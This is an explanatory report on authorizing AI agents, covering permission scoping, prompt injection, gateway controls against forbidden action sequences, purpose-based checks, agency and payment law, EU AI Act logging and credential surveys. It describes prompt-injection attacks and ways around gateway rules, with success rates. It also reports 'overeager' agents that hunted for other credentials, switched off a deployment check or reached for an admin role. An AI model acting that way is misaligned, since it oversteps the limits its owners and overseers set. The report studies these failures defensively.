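Some researchers want software to work out permissions afresh for each task. Nobody can misuse a credential that the system never issued. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies gave people broad roles because nobody could reset their permissions for every job, whereas an agent's task arrives as text that software can process. *CAPMAS* (2026) tests a model that matches requests with descriptions of tools. On synthetic requests, its best version found every needed permission about 91% of the time, while selecting at most 10 of 3,176 tools. That is impressive, but at that rate an agent handling dozens of requests a day would often lack a permission it needed.

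Sharma and colleagues drop the list of scopes altogether. In their system, PAuth, the text of the task is the grant:

1. The owner submits the task, and each service involved receives the text.
2. Each service uses a language model once to turn the text into a short program. Ordinary software derives from it the requests that the service should expect.
3. Services sign the values they return, so the agent can't invent a balance.
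4. When the agent makes a request, the service compares it with the expected one and asks the owner if they differ.

If the task is to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account and Citi reports $400, Chase will pay Citi $100. It won't pay $101 or pay anyone else without asking her.

In tests, PAuth blocked all 634 requests that departed from the task. It let all 100 legitimate tasks through, but only after the researchers had filled in missing details. With the original wording, 71 tasks went through and 29 led to a question for the user. One of the rewritten tasks had originally asked the agent to update a rent payment without giving the new amount.

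Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the owner reviews each task carefully before submitting it. But ambiguity is the main problem in a dispute about what the owner meant. The 29 questions are still a good sign, because PAuth left the missing details to the user instead of the agent.

Other options are to have the owner approve a readable scope, as South and colleagues propose, or to offer templates for common jobs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that neither comes with guarantees yet. The description must be simple enough for a non-expert to check and precise enough for software to enforce, and those aims conflict.

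### Instructions from an outsider

An agent with the right scopes may still end up acting for someone other than its owner. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. An attacker who lacks access to something makes the request through a program that has it.

Prompt injection is the usual way to make a language model use its permissions against its owner's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. Programmers can prevent a similar attack on databases by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the owner's instruction and the stranger's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls these models "inherently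 confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

The usual checks on a grant don't detect this, because the credential is genuine, the scope covers the action, and the right agent took it. A reviewer would need the text that the model received, which the model provider may have kept, and would need to know which decisions each source had authority over. Zhou and Zhang describe a grant that lets an agent send a summary to a partner's contact. A trusted directory can establish that the contact is Alice. But if a document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would require a new permission, which the document has no authority to give.

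The success rate of such attacks varies widely. Muruaga cites a contest in which some attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with Anthropic's automated check switched on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check, 5.83% succeeded, though OpenAI has since updated its check. The testers used attacks they had already devised, so a new attack could still succeed against a model that had a perfect score.

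David C prefers limits that don't rely on a model. One option is to give a model only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't delete the owner's files, but it also couldn't save the stranger's invoice to the owner's drive, which is the sort of job people want an assistant to do.

### Steps that are harmless on their own

An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and permission to email people outside the company. It can then email the documents to a competitor without exceeding either permission. Bucci and colleagues describe the same problem when permissions are granted separately and no system evaluates what they allow together.

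Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (August 2026) deals with this problem at the gateway between the agent and its tools. An administrator sorts the tools into types of action, such as "read", "write" and "send outside", and lists pairs of types that must not occur in the same session. The gateway records the types the agent has used and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. The list can also include longer sequences, such as a read, then a write, then an internal send, to stop attacks that avoid every forbidden pair.

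Muruaga proves that the listed pairs prevent every forbidden outcome under two main conditions. Each forbidden outcome must require at least one listed pair of actions, and the gateway must handle one action at a time. To bring about a forbidden outcome, an agent would have to take both actions in some listed pair, but the gateway refuses the second once the first is on record. The first condition is hard to meet because somebody has to think of every dangerous pair. In one test, removing a single pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%.

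The gateway also ties actions to the stated task. Whoever starts the session declares an objective, the resources and types of action it needs, and any resources that are off limits. The agent can't change this declaration. Software compares each action with the declaration by pattern matching, so no model has to judge what the owner meant. The declaration can also lift the ban on a pair of actions if the task requires both, such as reading a report and emailing it to a client.

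To test the gateway, Muruaga assumed that an attacker had full control of the model. The main test used 609 task-and-attack pairs from AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. After the agent's first legitimate step, the test software inserted the attacker's action. For two other public collections, Muruaga checked only whether the rules would block each action, without running a model.

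| Test set | Kind of attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 609 pairs | Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| | Changing records, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, 1,054 cases | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, 400 attack tools | Disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
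| | Stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |

In AgentDojo, 18 attacks got past the rules. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same type as the task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four succeeded because no rule prohibited reading and then deleting. Such a rule would interfere with any cleanup job, since an agent has to read files before deciding which to delete.

The rules also make agents less useful. Across 949 AgentDojo pairs, the share of tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strict setting and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions.

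The gateway doesn't check the details of a single permitted action, which is why so many direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent succeeded. The agent that deleted the tax records likewise took a permitted type of action in a permitted folder. The gateway also starts each session with an empty history, so an agent could read a document in one session and send it out in the next. The AgentDojo test inserted attacks at one fixed point, and Muruaga designed the more adaptive attacks in a separate test, so a patient outside attacker might succeed more often than the attacks in either test. PAuth checks amounts and recipients, which *Bounded Agents* does not, so combining the two could be useful.

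### Permission that outlives its reason

If an agent finishes a job at noon, its software may still renew the token overnight. The service will accept the new token because nothing in it shows that the job is over. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". An expiry date limits the damage, but they argue that permission should end when the reason for it ends, regardless of the expiry date. Approvals can become outdated in the same way. Zhou and Zhang mention an approved message that is still waiting to go out when the contact's details change, so the owner might no longer approve it.

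An owner may also lose the ability to direct or stop her agent. Bucci and colleagues want systems to track this ability using five states, from "normal" to "permanently incapacitated". If she becomes impaired, the agent should keep to what she approved beforehand and hold any new instructions until she recovers. If she stops responding, a person she designated earlier should take over.

This resembles a power of attorney and seems a reasonable aim. But the software would have to infer her condition from signs such as how quickly she responds, and a wrong inference could stop a healthy owner from instructing her own agent. Bucci and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to decide.

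### A recorded purpose or a model's judgment?

In *Permission isn't purpose*, a post from the software company Databricks, Sinha and Zaharia argue that current systems check who is acting but not why. In their product, an agent can draft a purpose for the session, but a person has to approve it and the agent can't widen it. The system then blocks any action outside the purpose or asks a person about it.

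*AAuth-Mission* (2026) borrows a similar idea from the military, where a commander sets the objective and the limits but doesn't approve every step. In an IETF draft by McGuinness, an approver also consents to a recorded "Mission", and the authorization server issues tokens only while the Mission is active. This would prevent the overnight renewal if somebody closes the Mission when the job is done.

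A reviewer benefits greatly from having a dated text that somebody approved before any dispute began. But *The Mission Model* acknowledges that the hashes protecting the text can't show whether the approver understood it. A broad purpose such as "Tidy up my finances" rules out almost nothing, while a narrow one may block steps that the owner would have wanted.

A person or program also has to compare each action with the purpose. Matching against fixed patterns is predictable but misses a lot, as Muruaga's calendar attacks show. A language model can consider more of the meaning, but the system then still depends on a model's judgment.

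Anthropic relies on that judgment in Claude Code. A second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something it shouldn't. It must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on code. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. The check would now block this, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. It would be hard to write a fixed rule for every request like that.

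Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than its experiment with human testers, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and a model graded the harm.

An early version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. For example, a request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not mention overwriting the project's history. The agent had misinterpreted its instructions in much the same way, so a second model may not be a very independent safeguard.

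Willison distrusts protections of this kind because a model may not give the same answer every time. He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. The sandbox is the stronger defense against an outsider's instructions, since no text can create an exception to a fixed rule. But if the sandbox contains the invoice folder, it would still allow the agent to delete the tax records in that folder.

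An action can still go against the owner's wishes even if the system records her purpose or uses a model to judge the action. Her recorded purpose is better evidence of what she wanted than a model's judgment, but a model is better at detecting when her words don't clearly cover an action. The model is then most useful for stopping the agent and having the system ask her, so that the record contains her answer instead of a guess.

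### When an agent breaks a limit to help

An agent can also break a written limit while doing exactly what the owner wanted. For example, an agent whose policy lets it delete files only in "Invoices 2015" might find an old invoice in another folder and delete that too. The owner may be delighted and approve the deletion the next day, but it still broke the policy.

Anthropic calls this behavior "overeager" and gives several examples from its own work. One agent that couldn't log in to a service searched for other credentials. Another failed a check before deploying software and tried again with the check switched off. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control. In each case, the user probably wanted the result the agent was trying to achieve.

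There are good reasons to count it as a breach when an agent exceeds a recorded limit to do what it thinks the owner would want. The agent is only guessing at her wishes, whereas she or her company decided on the limit. An agent that guesses wrongly also believes it is doing what she wants, so excusing every well-meant breach would make the limit nearly useless. The limit may also protect other people. A check on shared systems, for example, protects everyone who uses them, so one user's wishes may not be enough to set it aside.

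Wrongly set limits can also stop an obedient agent from doing what its owner wants, which presumably explains some of the failed tasks under Muruaga's strict setting. Bucci and colleagues accept that systems need exceptions, such as emergency access, but want designers to choose and justify them beforehand.

If there is no exception, the agent can look for another way or ask. When Anthropic's check blocks an action, the agent gets an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over. The check should block some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them. To go ahead, the user has to switch to another mode or run the command herself, which makes it much harder to blame the agent for misreading her wishes.

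## How do courts and regulators weigh declarations against records?

If the owner of the deleted tax records sues the operator, the judge has to rule for one side, whereas Zhao's reviewer can answer "undecidable". Courts use a *burden of proof*, a rule that determines which side loses on an issue if the evidence doesn't settle it. In most civil cases, the side with the burden has to show that its version is more likely than not. If the authorization server has lost its log for the crucial hour, the result may depend on which side had to prove permission.

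A court may also hold an owner to an action she never permitted, because the law protects people who had good reason to rely on her agent.

### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

These rules developed for human agents, such as an employee who buys supplies for a firm. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes US case law, and judges often follow it. Under the Restatement, an agent has *actual authority* to act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the owner has said or done, that the owner wants the agent to act in that way.

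Under this test, a court would ask what a reasonable agent would have understood from the owner's instruction, "Clear out my old invoices," and from her earlier dealings with the agent. Her private wishes and the scope of the token wouldn't decide the question. A reasonable bookkeeper would probably have left the tax records alone, or asked. The broad token is some evidence against her, because she approved it, but few people would read a consent screen as an order to delete everything it covers.

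*Apparent authority* protects outsiders. Suppose a firm tells a paper supplier that its buyer, Dana, can place orders, but privately tells Dana to spend no more than $1,000. If Dana orders $3,000 worth of paper, the firm has to pay. The supplier had no way to know about the limit, so it reasonably believed that Dana had authority, and that belief came from something the firm did. The firm may be able to recover the loss from Dana.

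Dana can't create this authority by claiming to have it, because the supplier's belief has to be based on something the firm said or did. An agent's message that "my owner approved this" therefore doesn't bind the owner by itself, though a grant that the owner approved and the agent shows to a shop might bind her.

Under *ratification*, if the firm learns what Dana did and keeps the paper anyway, the law treats the order as if the firm had authorized it from the start. The firm must know the important facts, and it can't accept part of a deal and reject the rest. So an action may be legally authorized by Wednesday even though the agent had no grant when it acted on Monday.

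### Do these rules apply to software?

Courts and regulators do not formally weigh declarations against records. Under the Restatement's commentary, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot legally be an agent or a principal.

US statutes let programs make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but only if the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind, a term the act doesn't define. Under the uniform act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any manner, including by showing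 that a security procedure worked. Tokens and signatures are therefore relevant evidence but not conclusive.

The uniform act's official comments also call such a program a tool and say that whoever employs it is generally responsible for the results. Taken strictly, this rule is harsher than the one for Dana. Unlike a person, a tool has no authority to exceed, so its owner might have to answer for everything it does. The drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt the rule.

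The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force until a country enacts it, offers a softer rule. By default, an automated system's action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on the action if they knew or should have known that this person could not reasonably have expected it. A shop that receives an order for 400 pairs of running shoes from a household's agent should probably check before sending them.

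Courts have already ruled on unexpected automated behavior. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal broke the exchange's contract. Because programs can't know anything, the majority looked at what the programmer had known and found no knowledge of a mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's policy page ruled this out. The Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, so the airline had to pay without any finding that the chatbot had authority.

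Scholars disagree about how much agency law can contribute. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds it useful for identifying problems such as discretion and divided loyalty, but doubts that usual remedies like incentives and monitoring will work well on software that acts very fast and is hard to interpret. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want the law to judge the people who use AI by objective standards, because the software has no intentions to examine. That approach fits the test for actual authority fairly well, because a court can ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same text without having to find out what the invoice agent believed.

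### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the disputes so far, the owner and someone else disagreed about what she had allowed. In the dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent, the user had given permission but the website had refused it.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It can also work inside the user's Amazon account and place orders.

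Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, according to an article in the National Law Review. Amazon's terms of service also require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a line of text called a "user-agent string". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to use one that would have revealed the Assistant, and Amazon complained that it couldn't distinguish the Assistant from a human customer. The lack of identification also weakens Amazon's logs as evidence. If a customer denied placing an order, the log might show only her account and an ordinary browser.

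Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon's CFAA claim required it to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She found that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The appeals court paused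 the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. Power Ventures had collected data from Facebook accounts with the users' consent, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that the users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook objected. It compared Power Ventures to a person who borrows a friend's key to open her safe-deposit box. The bank may still throw that person out for bringing a shotgun, even though the friend gave permission to open the box.

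McCarthy, a lawyer, objected in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* that the March order ignored what was new about the case, an agent acting for a user who had delegated the job to it.

### What the appeals court decided

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which went roughly like this:

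1. To "access" a computer under the CFAA means to gain entry to it.
2. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers never do so directly.
3. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not, by itself, amount to gaining entry.
4. The Assistant can't be the one that gains entry, because the law applies to people and companies.
5. The user therefore accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

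On the fourth point, the court wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also gave Perplexity the benefit of the doubt because the CFAA is both a criminal and a civil law. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The California claim failed too, because that law also applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

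The court found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not decide whether the access was authorized or whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. Chesney's distinction between the user's permission and the website's still stands. The court also limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and the facts before it, and did not address whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. It left open whether other evidence might show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant enough to have accessed Amazon's computers itself. Because this was an appeal over an injunction, the court judged how likely Amazon was to win and did not decide the case itself.

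The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If users are the ones accessing Amazon, they may also be the ones breaking its terms. Eric Goldman, on whose blog McCarthy's post appeared, asks what claims Amazon might have against them.

The decision depended heavily on who connects to whose servers. Rijo reports that a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others gave the clearest account of this, and that the court found it consistent with how both companies described the system. An undisputed description is a reasonable basis for a ruling, but server logs could still contradict it.

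### The sequel

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the appeal, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against what agents might do in their systems (MLex (2026)). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin (2026)) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. That accusation is only a declaration. But the August ruling covers only the facts that the court had then, so it may protect Perplexity less if Amazon can support the accusation with server records.

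Perplexity asked Chesney's court to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The latest ruling cut some claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (reported on 1 December by Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon must still prove those claims, but the ruling shows how little the August ruling settled, even for the same company and website.

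Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords. Constantin notes that both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law, the route the Ninth Circuit's footnote left open, instead of hacking law.

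### The owner's permission and the website's

Whether the owner permitted an action and whether the website did are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | Owner permitted it | Owner did not permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Website permitted it | Buying the first pair of running shoes | Deleting the tax records |
| Website refused it | Comet shopping on Amazon | The OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal, by OpenAI's account |

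A delegation credential that the owner signs is evidence only of her own permission, and she can't waive Amazon's right to set rules for its store. An OAuth token from the website's own authorization server is better evidence that the website agreed, because the website has usually registered the agent before issuing the token. An agent that works through the owner's browser, as the Assistant does, uses her login and leaves no such evidence.

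### Who has to prove that a payment was authorized?

Legislators have already settled much of this question for payments. Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies authorizing a payment, her bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical breakdown affected it. Even then, a record that her card or app was used is "not necessarily" enough to prove that she authorized the payment or was fraudulent or grossly negligent. A bank that alleges fraud or gross negligence must produce supporting evidence.

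This rule distinguishes a valid credential from a person's permission. The words "not necessarily" still allow a court to find the bank's log sufficient in a particular case. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace the directive's rules on payment disputes, but the directive's rules apply until the regulation takes effect.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act also puts the burden of proof on the bank when a consumer disputes a debit card payment or a transfer from her account. However, its definition of an unauthorized transfer, which matters for agents, excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave her card or login, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, if a relative or coworker has permission to make some payments and makes others, the consumer is fully liable for those too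 until she notifies the bank.

Suppose the shopping agent from the payment example buys the second pair of running shoes with its owner's debit card. In the EU, her bank would need to show that she consented to this payment, perhaps as part of a series. In the United States, the bank could argue that she must pay for the agent's mistake because she gave it her card. Software isn't a "person" under the US rules, so she might reply that this exception doesn't apply. But if the agent is only a tool, the bank can say she made the payment herself, and if the agent's operator counts as the person, the exception covers it. She would probably lose either way, though the outcome is less clear if a stranger's hidden instruction caused the purchase.

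US credit cards fall under a third rule. The card issuer has to prove that the use was authorized, but it can do so by showing apparent authority, so agency law applies again. If the use was unauthorized, the cardholder owes at most $50.

Businesses get much less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers wire transfers, a bank and a business can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it complied in good faith, the payment order generally counts as the business's, even if nobody there authorized it. The business can shift the loss to the bank by proving that whoever sent the order didn't get access through the business's own people or systems. That would be hard to prove if its own AI agent sent the order.

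| Payment | What the bank or card issuer has to prove | Effect of a record that every security check passed |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer payment | Authentication, accurate records and no breakdown, with more evidence if needed | Not necessarily enough |
| US consumer debit payment or transfer | That the consumer or someone she gave access to made it | Evidence, but not conclusive |
| US credit card payment | Actual, implied or apparent authority | Evidence, but not conclusive |
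| US business wire transfer | That it followed a reasonable agreed procedure in good faith | Usually enough, even without permission |

An agent's valid token could therefore settle a dispute over a firm's wire transfer but not the same dispute for a consumer in France. The consumer rules seem the better model for agents that people use at home, because few people can judge a security procedure before they agree to it. A firm can at least limit its agent's access to the account.

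### What the EU AI Act requires

Payment law decides what happens when evidence is insufficient, while the EU AI Act is meant to ensure that some evidence exists. The Act's requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These rules normally don't cover an agent that sorts invoices or a person's private use of an agent.

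The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the *deployer*, which uses it in its work. In this report's terms, a deployer is usually the owner, the operator or both. Four articles matter here:

| Article | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
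| 14 | Provider | People must be able to oversee the system, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed these duties. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

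Article 12 describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system works. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The Act doesn't specify the fields for other systems. A hiring agent's log could meet Article 12 without recording who gave the agent permission or what the permission covered.

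The Act also doesn't require hash chains, outside checkpoints or an independent record. A provider can keep the log on its own servers and still comply. Article 14 covers whether a person can intervene, but for most systems it leaves open how to prove later that someone did. The duty to keep logs applies only to logs "under their control", so there may be gaps when a provider, a cloud company and a deployer each hold part of the record.

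The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Under the payment directive, a customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorized payment, and people can often sue years after the event. A firm that deletes its logs after six months could comply with the Act and have none left when a dispute begins. But logs of what people asked an agent to do may contain a lot of personal data, and EU privacy law limits how long a company may keep it.

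Technical standards should supply some of the missing detail. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems. Europe's standards bodies have been working on prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight for the AI Act. Both were still drafts at the end of 2025. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the European Commission has cited a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A published ISO standard doesn't create that presumption by itself.

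### How courts admit a log

Before a US court considers what a log proves, the side offering it has to get it admitted. The main obstacle is the rule against *hearsay*, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made them.

Business records are an exception to the rule against hearsay. Under Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a firm can use a record that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the event, if the firm regularly kept such records as part of its work. The other side can still have it excluded by showing that the source or the method makes it untrustworthy. A log that an operator assembled for the trial wouldn't normally qualify.

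Many US courts do not treat logs that a machine generates without human input as hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker and coordinates placed automatically by Google Earth were not hearsay, because no person made the statement. By the same logic, the drive's automatic entry about 212 deleted files isn't hearsay, and an agent's report that "the owner approved this" may not be either. The second result is uncomfortable because an agent's report can be wrong in many of the ways a person's can.

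The side that offers such a log still has to authenticate it, for example by showing that the system produces accurate results. Since 2017, an expert's written certificate has often been able to replace live testimony for this, and a matching hash can show that a copy is identical to the original data. Neither the certificate nor the hash shows that the harness recorded what happened. In August 2025, US rule-makers published proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The earliest it could take effect is December 2027.

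Under EU law, a "qualified" electronic timestamp, which a supervised provider issues, carries a legal presumption that its time is accurate and that the data hasn't changed since. This could help an operator that regularly sends checkpoints to such a provider.

The British Post Office scandal shows what can go wrong when courts trust a party's own computer records too readily. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted based on shortfalls reported by the accounting system, Horizon. English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had little access to records that might have contained such evidence. In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts remotely.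 An owner who disputes an operator's log is in a similar position, because the best evidence of a fault may be in the operator's systems.

### A party's own statement, and missing records

US courts treat a party's statement differently depending on who offers it as evidence. If the operator emailed a colleague, "We never checked whether she meant the tax records too," the owner can use the email against the operator, even if it wasn't embarrassing when it was written. But the operator generally can't use its own email saying "She told us to delete everything" to prove that she did. Its staff would have to testify and face questions. Under this rule, once someone had proved who the MJ Rathbun operator was, a court could hear the operator's admission of very broad instructions far more easily than the denial that came with it.

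No general rule gives documents more weight than testimony. A judge may believe the owner when she says she never saw the confirmation, even though the harness's log contains the line "User confirmed: yes". But a witness is much harder to disbelieve when her account matches a record from an independent party.

Courts also have ways to deal with lost logs. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that can expect a lawsuit has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic data. If it doesn't, and data is lost that can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge can presume that the data was unfavorable only after finding that the party meant to keep it from the other side, so losing logs in a careless storage migration wouldn't usually be enough.

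The EU's new Product Liability Directive is stricter about withheld evidence. It applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. If the owner presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The owner would still need to prove the damage, and the directive wouldn't cover the loss of the tax records if they belonged to her business.

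## How widely are verifiable records kept, and what do they cost?

Courts can consider only records that someone kept. Nobody seems to have counted how many agents leave records that an outsider can check. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks and found no such records in any of them. The closest figures come from counts of the credentials that agents' tools accept and from surveys of companies that use agents.

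### Counts of credentials

Most of the counts cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, for example to query a database or post a message. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) is the source of the often-repeated finding that, of about 5,200 servers, 53% use static keys and only 8.5% use OAuth. The study is by Astrix Security, which sells products that manage agents' credentials.

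Skverer's team downloaded the README files (the instructions that developers write for users) of 5,205 GitHub projects and had a language model classify them. They didn't contact any servers. About 30% of the projects were not real MCP servers, so the percentages probably describe around 3,600. Another 26.4% mentioned credentials whose type the model couldn't identify, and some of those may use OAuth.

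Two studies tested live servers instead. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found servers through search engines and sent each one the protocol's opening message to confirm that the server worked. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 servers and sent test requests to 414 of them.

| | Skverer | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
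|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
| Sample | README files of about 3,600 servers | 7,973 live servers | 414 live servers |
| OAuth | 8.5% | 30.45% | 8.2% |
| Static keys or tokens | 53% | 29% | Not given |
| No authentication | Not given | 40.55% | Not given |

The samples differ too much to show a trend in OAuth use, which probably didn't rise to 30% and then fall sharply over the summer. Many of Skverer's servers run on the user's own computer, and Padilla's tests may have worked best on servers open to anyone.

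A server without authentication can log a request but can't connect it to an owner or an agent. This matters less than one might expect from the 40.55% figure, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. One, however, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, perhaps along with their logs.

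Using OAuth doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one security flaw in each. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. They left out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may well be safer.

Static keys persist partly because developers have no alternative. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), many of the services people want to connect to a model don't support OAuth, so the tools ask for long-lived keys.

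### Surveys of companies

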